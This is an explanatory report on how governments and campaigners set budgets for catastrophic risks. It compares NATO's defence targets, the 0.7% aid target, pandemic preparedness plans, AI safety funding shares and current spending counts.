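# Benchmarks and anchors for catastrophic-risk budgets

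## What is a spending benchmark for a catastrophic risk?

A spending benchmark for a catastrophic risk is an outside figure, such as a country's defence budget or the cost of its response to a pandemic, that people use to judge how much to spend on preventing a disaster. Governments, foundations and campaigners use such figures because they lack the usual guides to spending. A city planning its fire service can count the buildings that burned last year, and a household can compare the prices of insurance policies, but nobody sells protection against a nuclear war, and the worst disasters have never happened. Shulman and Thornley, who argue for more government spending in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Since no such event has occurred, they rely on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile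 Crisis, statistical extrapolation and trends in technology to estimate its probability. These methods give a rough probability but not a budget, so budget-makers use spending figures from elsewhere as a guide.

### The basic terms

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or impoverish a large share of a country's or the world's population. An existential risk is the chance of an event that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Legal definitions vary. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that would significantly harm or set back civilization worldwide, and "existential risk" only for human extinction. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold for a "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead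 or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Five billion deaths would be a hundred million times that casualty threshold. Two budgets for "catastrophic risk" may therefore cover quite different disasters, and anyone comparing them should check the definitions before the sums.

A reference point is any outside figure used to set or judge a budget. A benchmark is a reference point for judging an existing or proposed budget. An anchor is a reference point that a planner adjusts up or down to set a new budget.

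The same figure can serve as either. The economist Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests that a comparable outlay could be worthwhile. Someone who sets present AI safety spending beside the 4% and finds it small is using Covid-19 as a benchmark. A planner who started from 4% and scaled it up for a deadlier threat would be using it as an anchor. Jones himself calls the comparison a "suggestive benchmark" and does not lean on it heavily: the pandemic was short, and he sees little sign that 4% was the right amount. (An anchor in this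 sense is a deliberate starting point. The anchoring effect is something else, the psychological tendency of a judgement to stay close to a number that a person has already seen, even an irrelevant one.)

### Four kinds of reference point

**A share of national income.** NATO's *The Hague Summit Declaration* commits members to investing 5% of GDP a year in defence and related security spending by 2035. A share of GDP is easy to state and makes it possible to compare large and small countries. But it measures effort and doesn't account for the size of the threat, so a country whose income doubles will spend twice as much even if the danger hasn't changed.

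One kind of benchmark is the budget of a comparable programme, meaning what somebody has already paid to deal with a similar problem. The Covid-19 comparison is an example, if one treats lost output as the cost of the response. Shulman and Thornley use the same reasoning on a smaller scale to estimate the cost of protecting the United States against biological threats for a decade. They take the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested for five years and assume that the next five would need the same amount. This kind of benchmark is reliable only if the two cases are alike, and it carries over any mistake in the original figure.

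One benchmark is **a share of the activity that creates the risk**. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's idea that a tax on GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models, could pay for safety research. The idea doesn't include a rate, a common weakness of this approach, which settles who should pay more readily than how much. The approach also needs a risky activity to charge, so it can apply to AI developers, who have revenues and chip orders, but not to asteroid impacts, which no industry causes.

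One benchmark is the expected annual loss, which an insurer would calculate by multiplying the size of a loss by its annual probability. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and reckon that pandemics about as bad occur once a century, a probability of 1% a year. The expected loss is then $160 billion a year. By this measure, spending that much on prevention would make sense only if it removed the whole risk. Shulman and Thornley make the narrower claim that a programme lowering the annual probability by 0.2 percentage points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The method works well for Covid-19 because the probability can be based on historical frequency. For an unprecedented event, the probability is a judgement, and the expected loss is as uncertain as that judgement.

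Regulators also borrow figures that cap a risk without setting how much to spend on reducing it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* uses a comparison from British radiation safety. The National Radiological Protection Board requires the risk of serious harm from a nuclear waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year, and requires further reductions until it falls below 1 in a million. Accidents of this sort would typically kill fewer than ten people. The paper concludes that a consistent policy should treat a yearly risk above 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> of killing everyone on Earth as even less acceptable. This limit is less extreme than it looks, because with eight billion people alive, it means 0.000008 expected deaths a year, slightly fewer than a 1-in-a-million chance of killing ten. But a limit of this kind determines only whether an activity may go ahead, and meeting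 it could cost anything from a thousand dollars to a trillion.

### How economists put a price on a risk

A planner can calculate a share of national income, copy a comparable programme's budget or set a levy on a risky activity without estimating the risk itself. Calculating the expected loss does require an estimate of the risk, but it covers all the expected harm, and a programme usually prevents only part of that. Basing a budget on the harm a programme would prevent requires a few more concepts.

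Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most that a person or a society would give up to remove or reduce a risk. It is an upper limit on spending, not a budget. For risks of death, economists express it through the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people would pay for small reductions in the risk of death, per expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to eliminate a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. Researchers estimate the VSL by asking people what they would pay, or by observing how much extra workers earn in dangerous jobs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in an update effective March 2026, gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1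 million for 2012.

Jones uses a round figure of $10 million for the value of a life, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. This is more than annual American GDP per person, about $85,000, but it is a single sum covering all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more. If the danger will strike once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones estimates that the sum could justify investing 5–10% of income each year.

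This multiplication is difficult to justify because VSL studies often deal with risks of around 1 in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the planet, recounts the legal scholar Richard Posner's view that willingness to pay is not proportional to probability. People might refuse any sum of money to face a one-in-two chance of death, but ask for nothing to face a minuscule risk. Posner therefore picks a value of only $50,000 a life for an accelerator catastrophe. *The Black Hole Case* agrees that people behave this way but rejects his conclusion. It argues that asking for disproportionately little compensation for tiny risks is irrational and does not make the resulting deaths less costly. The dispute changes the answer by a factor of 200, even if both sides agree on the probability.

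Cost-benefit analysis compares a programme's cost with the monetary value of the harm its planners expect it to prevent. Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which they conservatively value at $646 billion. The programme therefore passes, but the 0.1-point estimate is a weak point because it is their own judgement. At the same valuation, a reduction of less than about 0.06 points would not justify spending the full $400 billion, although they think the true effect is nearer 0.5 points.

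A programme can pass a cost-benefit test as a whole and still be too big. The test measures the total return on a budget, but the right size depends on the marginal return, which is the risk reduction that the next unit of money buys. Suppose the first $1 billion prevents $3 billion of expected harm and the second prevents $0.6 billion. Together they prevent $3.6 billion of harm for $2 billion, but the second billion costs $0.4 billion more than the harm it prevents. Spending should therefore stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, and Jones builds his model on this rule.

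### Worth, usefulness and politics

People who disagree about a catastrophe budget are often answering different questions. One person may be estimating how much removing the risk would be worth, another how much planners can usefully spend, and a third how much a government will actually spend.

The *worth* of avoiding a disaster depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is and how much people value their lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates this worth for a planner acting in humanity's interest. Even with the low estimates of AI risk associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk. A figure like this doesn't depend on whether anyone knows of a project worth funding.

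The *usefulness* of spending depends on the projects it funds. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) asked how much risk reduction the underlying study assumed per dollar. The commenter also worried about what would happen if a government suddenly spent $100 billion a year, since people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. This is one person's opinion, not a measurement, but risk reduction per dollar does matter. According to Gilson, the best level of spending was zero in about a third of Jones's simulations, because the risk was negligible or the money would not have reduced it.

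Estimates of how much it is worth spending on a risk can be far higher than estimates of how much can be spent usefully, even among people who agree that governments spend too little. Gilson reports that Jones's modelling supports American spending of at least 1% of GDP on AI risk, or more than $310 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade. Jones assumes a general relation between spending and risk and solves for the best amount, while Shulman and Thornley add up the costs of specific measures. IFP, an American think tank, asks Congress for at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. Because that request covers only one office, comparing it with the $310 billion would give almost no evidence about which figure is right.

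The politics of a spending benchmark involve voters, rivals and allies. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations would impose heavy burdens on people now alive for minuscule cuts in risk, and that a democratic government would lose most of its support if it tried this. They prefer cost-benefit analysis partly because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay. On their cautious figures, a $1 trillion measure that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

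A planner also cannot count on governments to keep using the same methods. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of its air-pollution rules while it considered other techniques. The agency said its old estimates had conveyed more certainty than was justified.

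### One risk, four budgets

Suppose a country has 50 million people and a GDP of $2 trillion. A new industry there grows engineered microbes in large tanks and sells $40 billion of products a year. Scientists estimate a 0.1% chance each year of a deadly escape, which they expect would kill 500,000 people. Four officials propose annual safety budgets, each starting from a different reference point.

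| Reference point | Calculation | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| Share of national income | 1% of $2 trillion | $20 billion |
| Comparable programme | Same as the country's nuclear safety inspectorate | $0.3 billion |
| Share of the risky activity | 5% of $40 billion in sales | $2 billion |
| Expected loss | 0.1% × 500,000 deaths × $10 million | $5 billion |

The largest budget is 67 times the smallest. The four budgets also change for different reasons. If better evidence lowers the chance of an escape to 0.01% a year, the expected loss drops to $0.5 billion and the other three budgets stay the same. If the industry doubles its sales, the levy brings in $4 billion, even if the new tanks are perfectly safe.

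Suppose engineers know of only one remedy, a sealing system that costs $0.8 billion a year and halves the original risk. It prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, so the country should buy it. The official who copied the nuclear inspectorate's budget cannot afford it, while the official who asked for 1% of GDP can buy it and has $19.2 billion left, with no other remedy to fund.

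## Which reference points have governments and campaigners used?

The spending benchmarks with the longest records come from defence and foreign aid. Aid donors have had a target since 1970 and NATO since 2006, long enough to see who chose the numbers, how they chose them and whether governments met them. Pandemic planners and AI safety campaigners have a shorter record, but they have tried a wider range of comparisons.

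### NATO's 2% and 5%

NATO based its guideline of 2% of GDP on what its members already spent, not on an estimate of the forces needed to deter an attack. Rynning, in *Why NATO’s defence pledge matters*, recounts that staff at the alliance's headquarters calculated a median of 2.05% from defence budgets between 1991 and 2003. Half the allies already spent more than 2%, so only the other half would have to increase their spending to meet the target. Defence ministers adopted it in 2006. According to Marias (2025), in *From 2006 Riga NATO Summit to The Hague 2025 NATO Summit*, governments thought it achievable and hoped it would narrow the gap with the United States, which spent a far larger share of its income on defence.

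Even so, most allies missed it. European defence spending fell after 2006, and by 2013 only the United States, Estonia, Britain and Greece met the guideline. Greece was in a depression, and a shrinking economy raises the ratio even if defence spending does not increase. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO's leaders promised to "aim to move towards" 2% within a decade. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2015), an American research institute, describes this wording as the least the allies could agree on without abandoning the yardstick. The leaders also promised to aim for real increases in defence spending as their economies grew, but would not promise to keep pace with that growth.

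Another Carnegie Endowment (2015) paper calls the 2% target "practically useless" as a measure of how fairly allies share the burden, and even worse as a measure of how they share risk. NATO's accounting rules lend some support to this complaint. They count retired soldiers' pensions as defence spending but exclude civil defence, so a country can raise its reported spending without becoming harder to attack. Rynning defends the target, pointing out that it is one of 11 indicators, that others cover how many forces an ally can deploy and sustain, and that the 2014 pledge tied the money to known gaps in equipment. Techau (2015), in *The Politics of 2 Percent*, took a middle position. He thought it unrealistic to expect every ally to reach 2%, but observed that the figure had come to matter for more than the spending it measures.

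NATO reports that defence spending by the European allies and Canada eventually rose, from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025. In 2025 alone they added more than $90 billion, a rise of nearly 20% in real terms. The 2% guideline probably explains little of this, because it was also in place from 2006 to 2014, when budgets fell. Russia's behaviour and the pressure from Washington had changed since then. The target may have helped by giving governments that were already frightened a number to agree on.

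At The Hague in June 2025, NATO leaders raised the target to 5% of GDP by 2035. Choi reports in *Nato leaders agree to 5% defence spending goal in annual summit* that the decision largely endorsed President Trump's demands on the European allies. Under NATO's summit declaration, at least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence and to meeting the alliance's Capability Targets, which set out the forces each ally should provide. Up to 1.5% can go to related purposes such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, preparing civilians for emergencies and strengthening the arms industry. The Capability Targets bring the 3.5% closer to a costed need than the old 2% was, although the declaration doesn't include a calculation of the percentage from the forces required. The 1.5% is much looser, since a government could meet part of it with bridges and cables it already planned to build.

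Bolouri, Lohse and Qari (2026), in *Can Europe Deliver NATO’s Five Percent?*, describe the new target as a heavy demand on the European members. The European allies and Canada must raise defence spending from 2.3% to 3.5% of GDP in ten years, an increase of 1.2 percentage points, after adding 0.9 points in the previous eleven. The allies have agreed to submit annual plans and to review the arrangement in 2029.

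### The 0.7% aid target

Rich countries have a much older target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income. Clemens and Moss (2005), in *Ghost of 0.7%*, trace it to 1958, when the World Council of Churches called for at least 1% of rich countries' income to go to poor countries in grants and loans. The Council left no record of how it arrived at 1%. Clemens and Moss suspect that it chose a round number about twice the existing flow of public and private capital, around 0.5%. The United Nations General Assembly took up the 1% figure in 1960 as a "hope".

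Economists then reached roughly the same number by calculation. They assumed that a country's output grows in step with its stock of capital. If a country produces $100 million a year and needs $4 of capital for each $1 of annual output, it has $400 million of capital. To grow by 5%, it must invest 5% of that, or $20 million. If its people save only $15 million, the other $5 million has to come from abroad. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan and Hollis Chenery used more elaborate versions of this method. Rosenstein-Rodan estimated that developing countries needed $5.7 billion a year in the early 1960s, and Chenery estimated that they needed $7.4 billion in 1962 and would need $10–17 billion by 1970. The rich countries' combined income in 1961 was about $1.03 trillion, so a need of around $10 billion was about 1% of it.

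That 1% covered all capital, including private investment. In 1968, UN staff assumed that governments would keep supplying two thirds to three quarters of the total, and suggested an aid target of 0.75%. A year later, an international commission under Lester Pearson, a former prime minister of Canada, settled on 0.7%. Sartaj Aziz, who worked for the commission, told Clemens and Moss that the staff had debated 0.70% against 0.75%. They thought 0.6% was too modest, since aid had already reached 0.54% in 1961 and France was giving 0.72% by 1968. They chose 0.7% as a "simple, attainable and adequate" target. The exact figure therefore reflected a judgement about what donors would accept, though its rough size came from a growth model.

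Clemens and Moss then run essentially the same method on figures for 1963 and 2003. Their formula for the capital that poor countries need from abroad, as a share of rich countries' income, is

capital need = (poor countries' GDP ÷ rich countries' GDP) × (k × g − s)

where k is the capital needed per dollar of annual output, g is the growth target and s is the share of GDP that poor countries save. They set k at 3.5 and g at 6%, so poor countries must invest 3.5 × 6% = 21% of their GDP. Multiplying the result by aid's share of capital flows gives the implied aid target.

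| | Poorest countries, 1963 | Poorest countries, 2003 | All developing countries, 1963 | All developing countries, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic savings, % of GDP | 13.1 | 20.3 | 17.8 | 28.0 |
| Capital need, % of rich countries' GDP | 0.64 | 0.03 | 1.07 | −1.76 |
| Aid as a share of capital flows | 75% | 36% | 75% | 8% |
| Implied aid target, % of rich countries' GDP | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.14 |

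The 1963 columns are close to the historical targets. By 2003 the poorest countries were saving almost all of the 21% themselves, and the rich countries' economies had grown so much that the remaining gap was a tiny fraction of their income. Taken literally, the last column means developing countries as a whole should have sent aid to rich ones. The result depends somewhat on the inputs. With $4 of capital per dollar of output, a value some 1960s economists used, the 2003 target for the poorest countries rises to about 0.05%, still a small fraction of 0.7%.

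Clemens and Moss do not recommend 0.01%, because they think the growth model was always wrong. They use the rerun to show that donors kept the target long after the model's inputs had changed. They would rather base aid budgets on what recipients need and what aid achieves, but they concede that economists understand the effects of aid too poorly to calculate a budget this way. This weakens their case for giving up the target, because donors still have to set a budget and can't yet use the better method.

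Few donors have met the 0.7% target. The General Assembly's 1970 resolution asked each rich country to "exert its best efforts", and the Nixon administration declined to commit even to that. Clemens and Moss find no UN document in which a government promised to reach 0.7%. In 2005, Britain, France, Finland, Ireland, Belgium and Spain made their own promises to reach it by 2015. The OECD (2026) reports that only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded 0.7% in 2025, so none of those six did. Donors as a group gave 0.26% of their income that year, about half the share they gave in 1961, before anyone had proposed an aid target.

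Clemens and Moss (2007), in *The ghost of 0.7 per cent*, conclude that the goal has failed as a lobbying tool and that campaigners should drop it. That may be too harsh, since nobody knows how little donors would have given without it. But the target did not protect aid when priorities changed. Aid fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), which uses a slightly different measure, projects a further fall to 0.23% of donors' income in 2026 and 0.21% by 2028. The OECD names pressure to spend more on defence and security as one cause. The aid and defence benchmarks are of the same type and compete for the same budgets, but neither helps governments decide which should take priority.

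### Pandemic plans and the Apollo programme

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group of former American politicians and officials, proposed in *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (January 2021) that the United States spend about $10 billion a year to end the threat of pandemics by 2030. The commission, which consulted more than 125 experts, borrowed the moon programme's name because of its deadline, scale and political commitment. It also noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because Apollo had one goal while biodefence needs many separate advances. The report lists 15 technology priorities, from vaccines to laboratory safety.

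The commission also defended the cost by calling $10 billion a year a small fraction of the cost of Covid-19, and it asked Congress to base funding on the size of the threat instead of past appropriations. This request is sensible, because agencies that start from last year's budget will carry over its underfunding. But the size of a threat does not determine how large a programme should be, since $1 billion and $100 billion are both small fractions of Covid-19's $16 trillion cost.

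The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), published that September, proposed spending $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing budgets. Officials reached this total by adding up the costs of 12 goals. The plan allotted $24.2 billion to vaccines, $11.8 billion to drugs for treating infections and $5 billion to diagnostic tests, together 63% of the total. Early warning received $3.1 billion, and the prevention of laboratory accidents and biological weapons $2 billion. The plan used Apollo as a model of management, calling for a "Mission Control" office that would hold the money, set milestones and be accountable for progress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) added the Human Genome Project as a second example of a long national effort with benefits beyond its original aim.

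The White House used other comparisons for the cost, pointing out that it would be much smaller each year than American spending on missile defence ($20 billion) or on preventing terrorism ($170 billion). Spread over 7 to 10 years, $65.3 billion is $6.5–9.3 billion a year, or between a third and a half of the missile defence budget. Officials already had their total and used missile defence as a benchmark to make it look reasonable. The comparison would persuade someone who thinks missile defence is worth $20 billion, but a taxpayer who considers missile defence a waste has no reason to accept it.

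The White House also made an economic argument. It used the same expected-loss method as Shulman and Thornley, but assumed a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 every 20 years instead of every century, which raises the average loss from $160 billion a year to $800 billion. The disagreement about frequency has a limited effect on the case for the plan, which at $9.3 billion a year would break even by preventing 1.2% of the larger loss or 5.8% of the smaller one. The argument lacks an estimate of how much of the loss the plan would prevent.

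The Bipartisan Commission praised the proposal and urged higher funding in *Commission Commends White House for Pandemic Preparedness Plan* (2021). According to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*, the administration hoped to get the first $15 billion from a large spending bill that was not certain to pass, and the rest over the following decade. The Senate never passed the bill in that form, and Congress did not fund the administration's 2022 request for $88.2 billion either.

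International bodies have also proposed budgets for pandemic preparedness without using the moon landing as a reference point. In 2021 a panel appointed by the G20, the group of large economies, asked for at least $75 billion in additional international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year worldwide. They added up the cost of the capacities that countries and global institutions would need, such as disease surveillance and laboratories. After subtracting the money they expected from existing sources, they found a gap of about $10.5 billion a year for new international funding to fill.

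Costed needs of this kind also involve a lot of judgement, as the difference between $15 billion and $10.5 billion suggests. But they have an advantage over a figure like 0.7%, because a critic can dispute a single item, such as the price of a laboratory network, and see how the total changes. The White House plan has the same advantage, even though its officials also invoked Apollo.

Pandemic funding still fell short, despite the better arithmetic behind its benchmark. The Pandemic Fund, which donors set up at the World Bank in 2022, opened with pledges of about $1.4 billion, less than a seventh of one year's funding gap. The OECD projects that aid for controlling infectious diseases other than malaria and tuberculosis will fall by up to 40.4% between 2024 and 2026. Meanwhile, NATO governments added $90 billion in a year towards targets with far weaker arithmetic behind them. Governments'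 willingness to pay seems to depend little on how soundly a benchmark was derived.

### A share of AI research

AI safety campaigners have mostly asked for a share of spending on AI research, the activity that creates the risk. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and their colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. They described this as comparable to the funding for making AI systems more capable. They also estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. If safety's share of funding is similar to its share of publications, which is a rough assumption, the proposal would increase that share at least tenfold.

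The one-third figure is based on the view that developers should take a technology's dangers about as seriously as its powers, not on a list of research projects and their prices. Like any levy on a risky activity, the required spending grows with the activity, which makes sense if faster development brings more danger. But a company that raised its research budget from $9 billion to $18 billion would have to spend another $3 billion on safety whether or not there were enough trained researchers to use it. Companies would also have a reason to stretch the definition of safety. For example, work that stops a chatbot from insulting customers protects both sales and the public, so it could be classified as either commercial or safety spending.

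OpenAI made a pledge of this type in July 2023. It set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power acquired later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI published neither the amount of computing power nor a schedule for handing it over, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

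The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI had never supplied the promised 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Leike had left the company and *Fortune*'s sources were anonymous, but their accounts agree. A voluntary share of a private company's resources lasts only as long as its managers want it to, and OpenAI's managers had other uses for the chips.

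Legislators could make such a share compulsory. California's 2025 act on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but lets them set their own safety budgets.

### Ice cream, hamburgers and armies

Some comparisons are meant to shock. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord observes that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on preventing its own extinction or permanent ruin. The ice cream market was worth about $60 billion in 2018. He also notes that the body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, while an average McDonald's cost $2.8 million to run.

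These comparisons are good evidence of neglect. Few people would say that ice cream matters more than human survival, and the gap is so wide that errors in either figure hardly affect the result. But the comparisons are useless for setting a budget. A planner who used them as anchors would get $2.8 million from the restaurant and $60 billion a year from the ice cream, more than 20,000 times as much. Spending on ice cream also has no bearing on the danger from engineered viruses. The restaurant comparison covers only one treaty's support office and leaves out what governments spend on defending themselves against disease, which in the White House plan alone would have been billions of dollars a year.

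*A better "Statement on AI Risk?"*, a draft open letter by anonymous campaigners, compares American spending on AI safety with military spending. The United States spends about $800 billion a year on its military and, by the drafters' estimate, less than $0.1 billion on AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. The drafters claim that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than people, is as likely to invade the country as all foreign states combined. They conclude that habit alone explains the difference in spending. They respond to the objection that American forces also protect other countries by noting that all American foreign aid totals only about $100 billion a year.

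The letter's estimates vary in quality. To support the $0.1 billion figure, the drafters cite a $10 million budget for the government's AI Safety Institute and a worldwide total of $0.1–0.2 billion from all funders. Counting only the institute's budget would make the ratio 80,000 to 1. For the danger from AI, they cite surveys on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The median estimate was 2.1% among superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 5–12% among AI experts and 5% among the public. They cite no comparable survey on foreign invasion, so their claim that the two dangers are equal rests on their own judgement.

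Even if they are right about that, the two budgets needn't be equal, because their marginal returns may differ. Militaries know how to turn money into ships and trained soldiers, while AI safety researchers disagree about which of their methods work.

In a later version, the drafters replied by assuming that spending 10% more would reduce either risk by a similar proportion, and added that even a 50% chance of this being true for AI would leave the expected benefit at half the military's level. If the assumption holds, their argument is much stronger than its critics allow. Spending 10% more costs $10 million for AI safety and $80 billion for the military, so if the two risks are equal, the AI safety money would buy far more risk reduction per dollar even at half the effect. The dispute then depends on the assumption, and nobody has measured how much a 10% larger safety budget reduces the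 risk from AI.

The assumption also fixes only the ratio between the two budgets. A government could satisfy it by raising AI safety spending to $800 billion, cutting defence spending to $0.1 billion, or setting both at the same level somewhere in between. To choose among these options, it would need to know what $800 billion of defence is worth.

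## How much is spent on catastrophic risks now, and how is it counted?

The campaigners' ratio of 8,000 to 1 between American military and AI safety spending depends heavily on what they count as AI safety spending. Any comparison between a budget and a benchmark has this problem. No single set of accounts covers catastrophic risks, so health agencies, energy officials and volunteers each count spending in their own field by their own rules.

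### The latest figures

The narrowest official American count of pandemic spending covers medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests. It comes from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which leads the government's planning for health emergencies. Its *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) adds up the money Congress gives four health agencies for this work. The OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* counts much more, including some immunisation programmes, disease surveillance and national laboratories. For global spending, the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025) uses a similarly broad count from an OECD working paper, *Smart spending to combat global health threats*.

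The US Department of Energy builds nuclear weapons and works to stop other countries and terrorists from getting them. Its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2025) gives the budget for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA budget increase driven by weapons activities, no nuclear testing line item* (2026) gives the budget for the warheads. On climate, *World Energy Investment 2025*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), estimates how much companies, households and governments invest in clean energy. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest, lists the main donors to AI safety and what they give.

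| Risk | Annual spending | Who counted | What the figure includes | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics, narrow | $6.7 billion (US, fiscal 2025) | ASPR | Countermeasures against pandemics and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks | Public |
| Pandemics, broad | $279 per person, about $95 billion (US, 2023) | OECD | Also some immunisation, surveillance and laboratories | In rich countries, 85% public and 15% private |
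| Pandemics, broad | $230 billion (world, 2022) | G20 High Level Independent Panel | Much the same as the OECD | Public and private, including foreign aid |
| Nuclear war and terrorism, narrow | $2.4 billion (US, fiscal 2025) | Department of Energy | Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and nuclear terrorism | Public |
| Nuclear deterrence | $20.4 billion (US, fiscal 2026) | ExchangeMonitor | Maintaining and producing warheads | Public |
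| Climate mitigation | $2.2 trillion (world, 2025) | IEA | Renewable and nuclear power, grids, storage, efficiency and electrification | Corporate, household and public |
| AI safety, donors | $0.55 billion (world, 2025) | *AI safety funder bulletin* | Grants from the main funders | Philanthropic |
| AI safety, government | $0.01 billion (US) | Drafters of the open letter on AI risk | One institute | Public |
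| AI safety, laboratories | No published total | | Companies' own safety staff and computing power | Corporate |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the risks. The IEA's total for climate mitigation is 4,000 times what donors give to AI safety, but it includes solar panels that people bought to save on their electricity bills.

### AI safety: published figures and guesses

The donors' $0.55 billion is the sum of the bulletin's entries for 2025. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) provided $400 million of it. The bulletin's compiler took this figure from the foundation's public list of grants, so it excludes any unpublished grants. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, though the compiler doubts that this changes the total much.

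The 2026 entries total about $1.8 billion and involve more guesswork. The compiler entered $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. The total on Longview's website had risen by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June, and the compiler doubled that increase to cover the full year. The compiler estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, when the foundation had announced $130 million in grants. Its programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so a strict count of spending against an AI catastrophe would exclude part of the $250 million.

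Estimates in this field go out of date quickly. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, and *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) repeats about $50 million for the same year. Donors alone now give more than ten times that. The campaigners' estimate of less than $0.1 billion for the United States also looks too low. Counting Coefficient Giving's grants would by itself cut the campaigners' ratio from 8,000:1 to 2,000:1.

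The government figure in the table covers only the American AI Safety Institute. IFP's $84 million figure for the institute's successor is a funding request, so it doesn't count as spending.

The largest gap is spending by AI companies, which don't publish their safety budgets. Outsiders count safety staff instead, but those counts are also uncertain. A reader of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* objected that it included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The author agreed to add more companies, and said the staff numbers for policy and other non-technical organisations relied on guesses about how many people there worked on AI safety. Converting staff numbers into dollars requires more guesses. If the companies employ 500 safety researchers at $500,000 each, they spend $250 million a year. If they employ 1,000 at $1 million each and spend the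 same amount again on computing power, the total is $2 billion, well above what all the donors gave in 2025.

### Spending that helps by accident

Hospitals treat pandemic victims, and solar farms cut emissions that could lead to a climate disaster, but their owners would build many of them even without these risks. Including this spending can multiply a total for catastrophic risks by ten or by several hundred.

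The total for nuclear risk depends heavily on what is counted. The American total is $2.4 billion if it includes only non-proliferation, and nearly ten times that if it also includes the warhead budget. Someone who believes that all American forces help to deter a nuclear attack could include the whole defence budget, which *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (Liang and Flatoff, 2026) puts at $1.05 trillion for fiscal 2026, more than 400 times the non-proliferation figure.

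People also disagree about whether deterrence reduces the risk. The Navy plans to spend $2 billion this fiscal year on a nuclear-capable cruise missile, almost as much as the entire non-proliferation budget. Supporters would say the missile protects against nuclear war, and critics would say it makes one more likely. Accounting rules can't settle that disagreement, so a careful count should list deterrence separately. The gap between deterrence and non-proliferation spending is likely to grow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, the government has requested $27.44 billion for warheads in 2027 and $2.39 billion for non-proliferation and counterterrorism.

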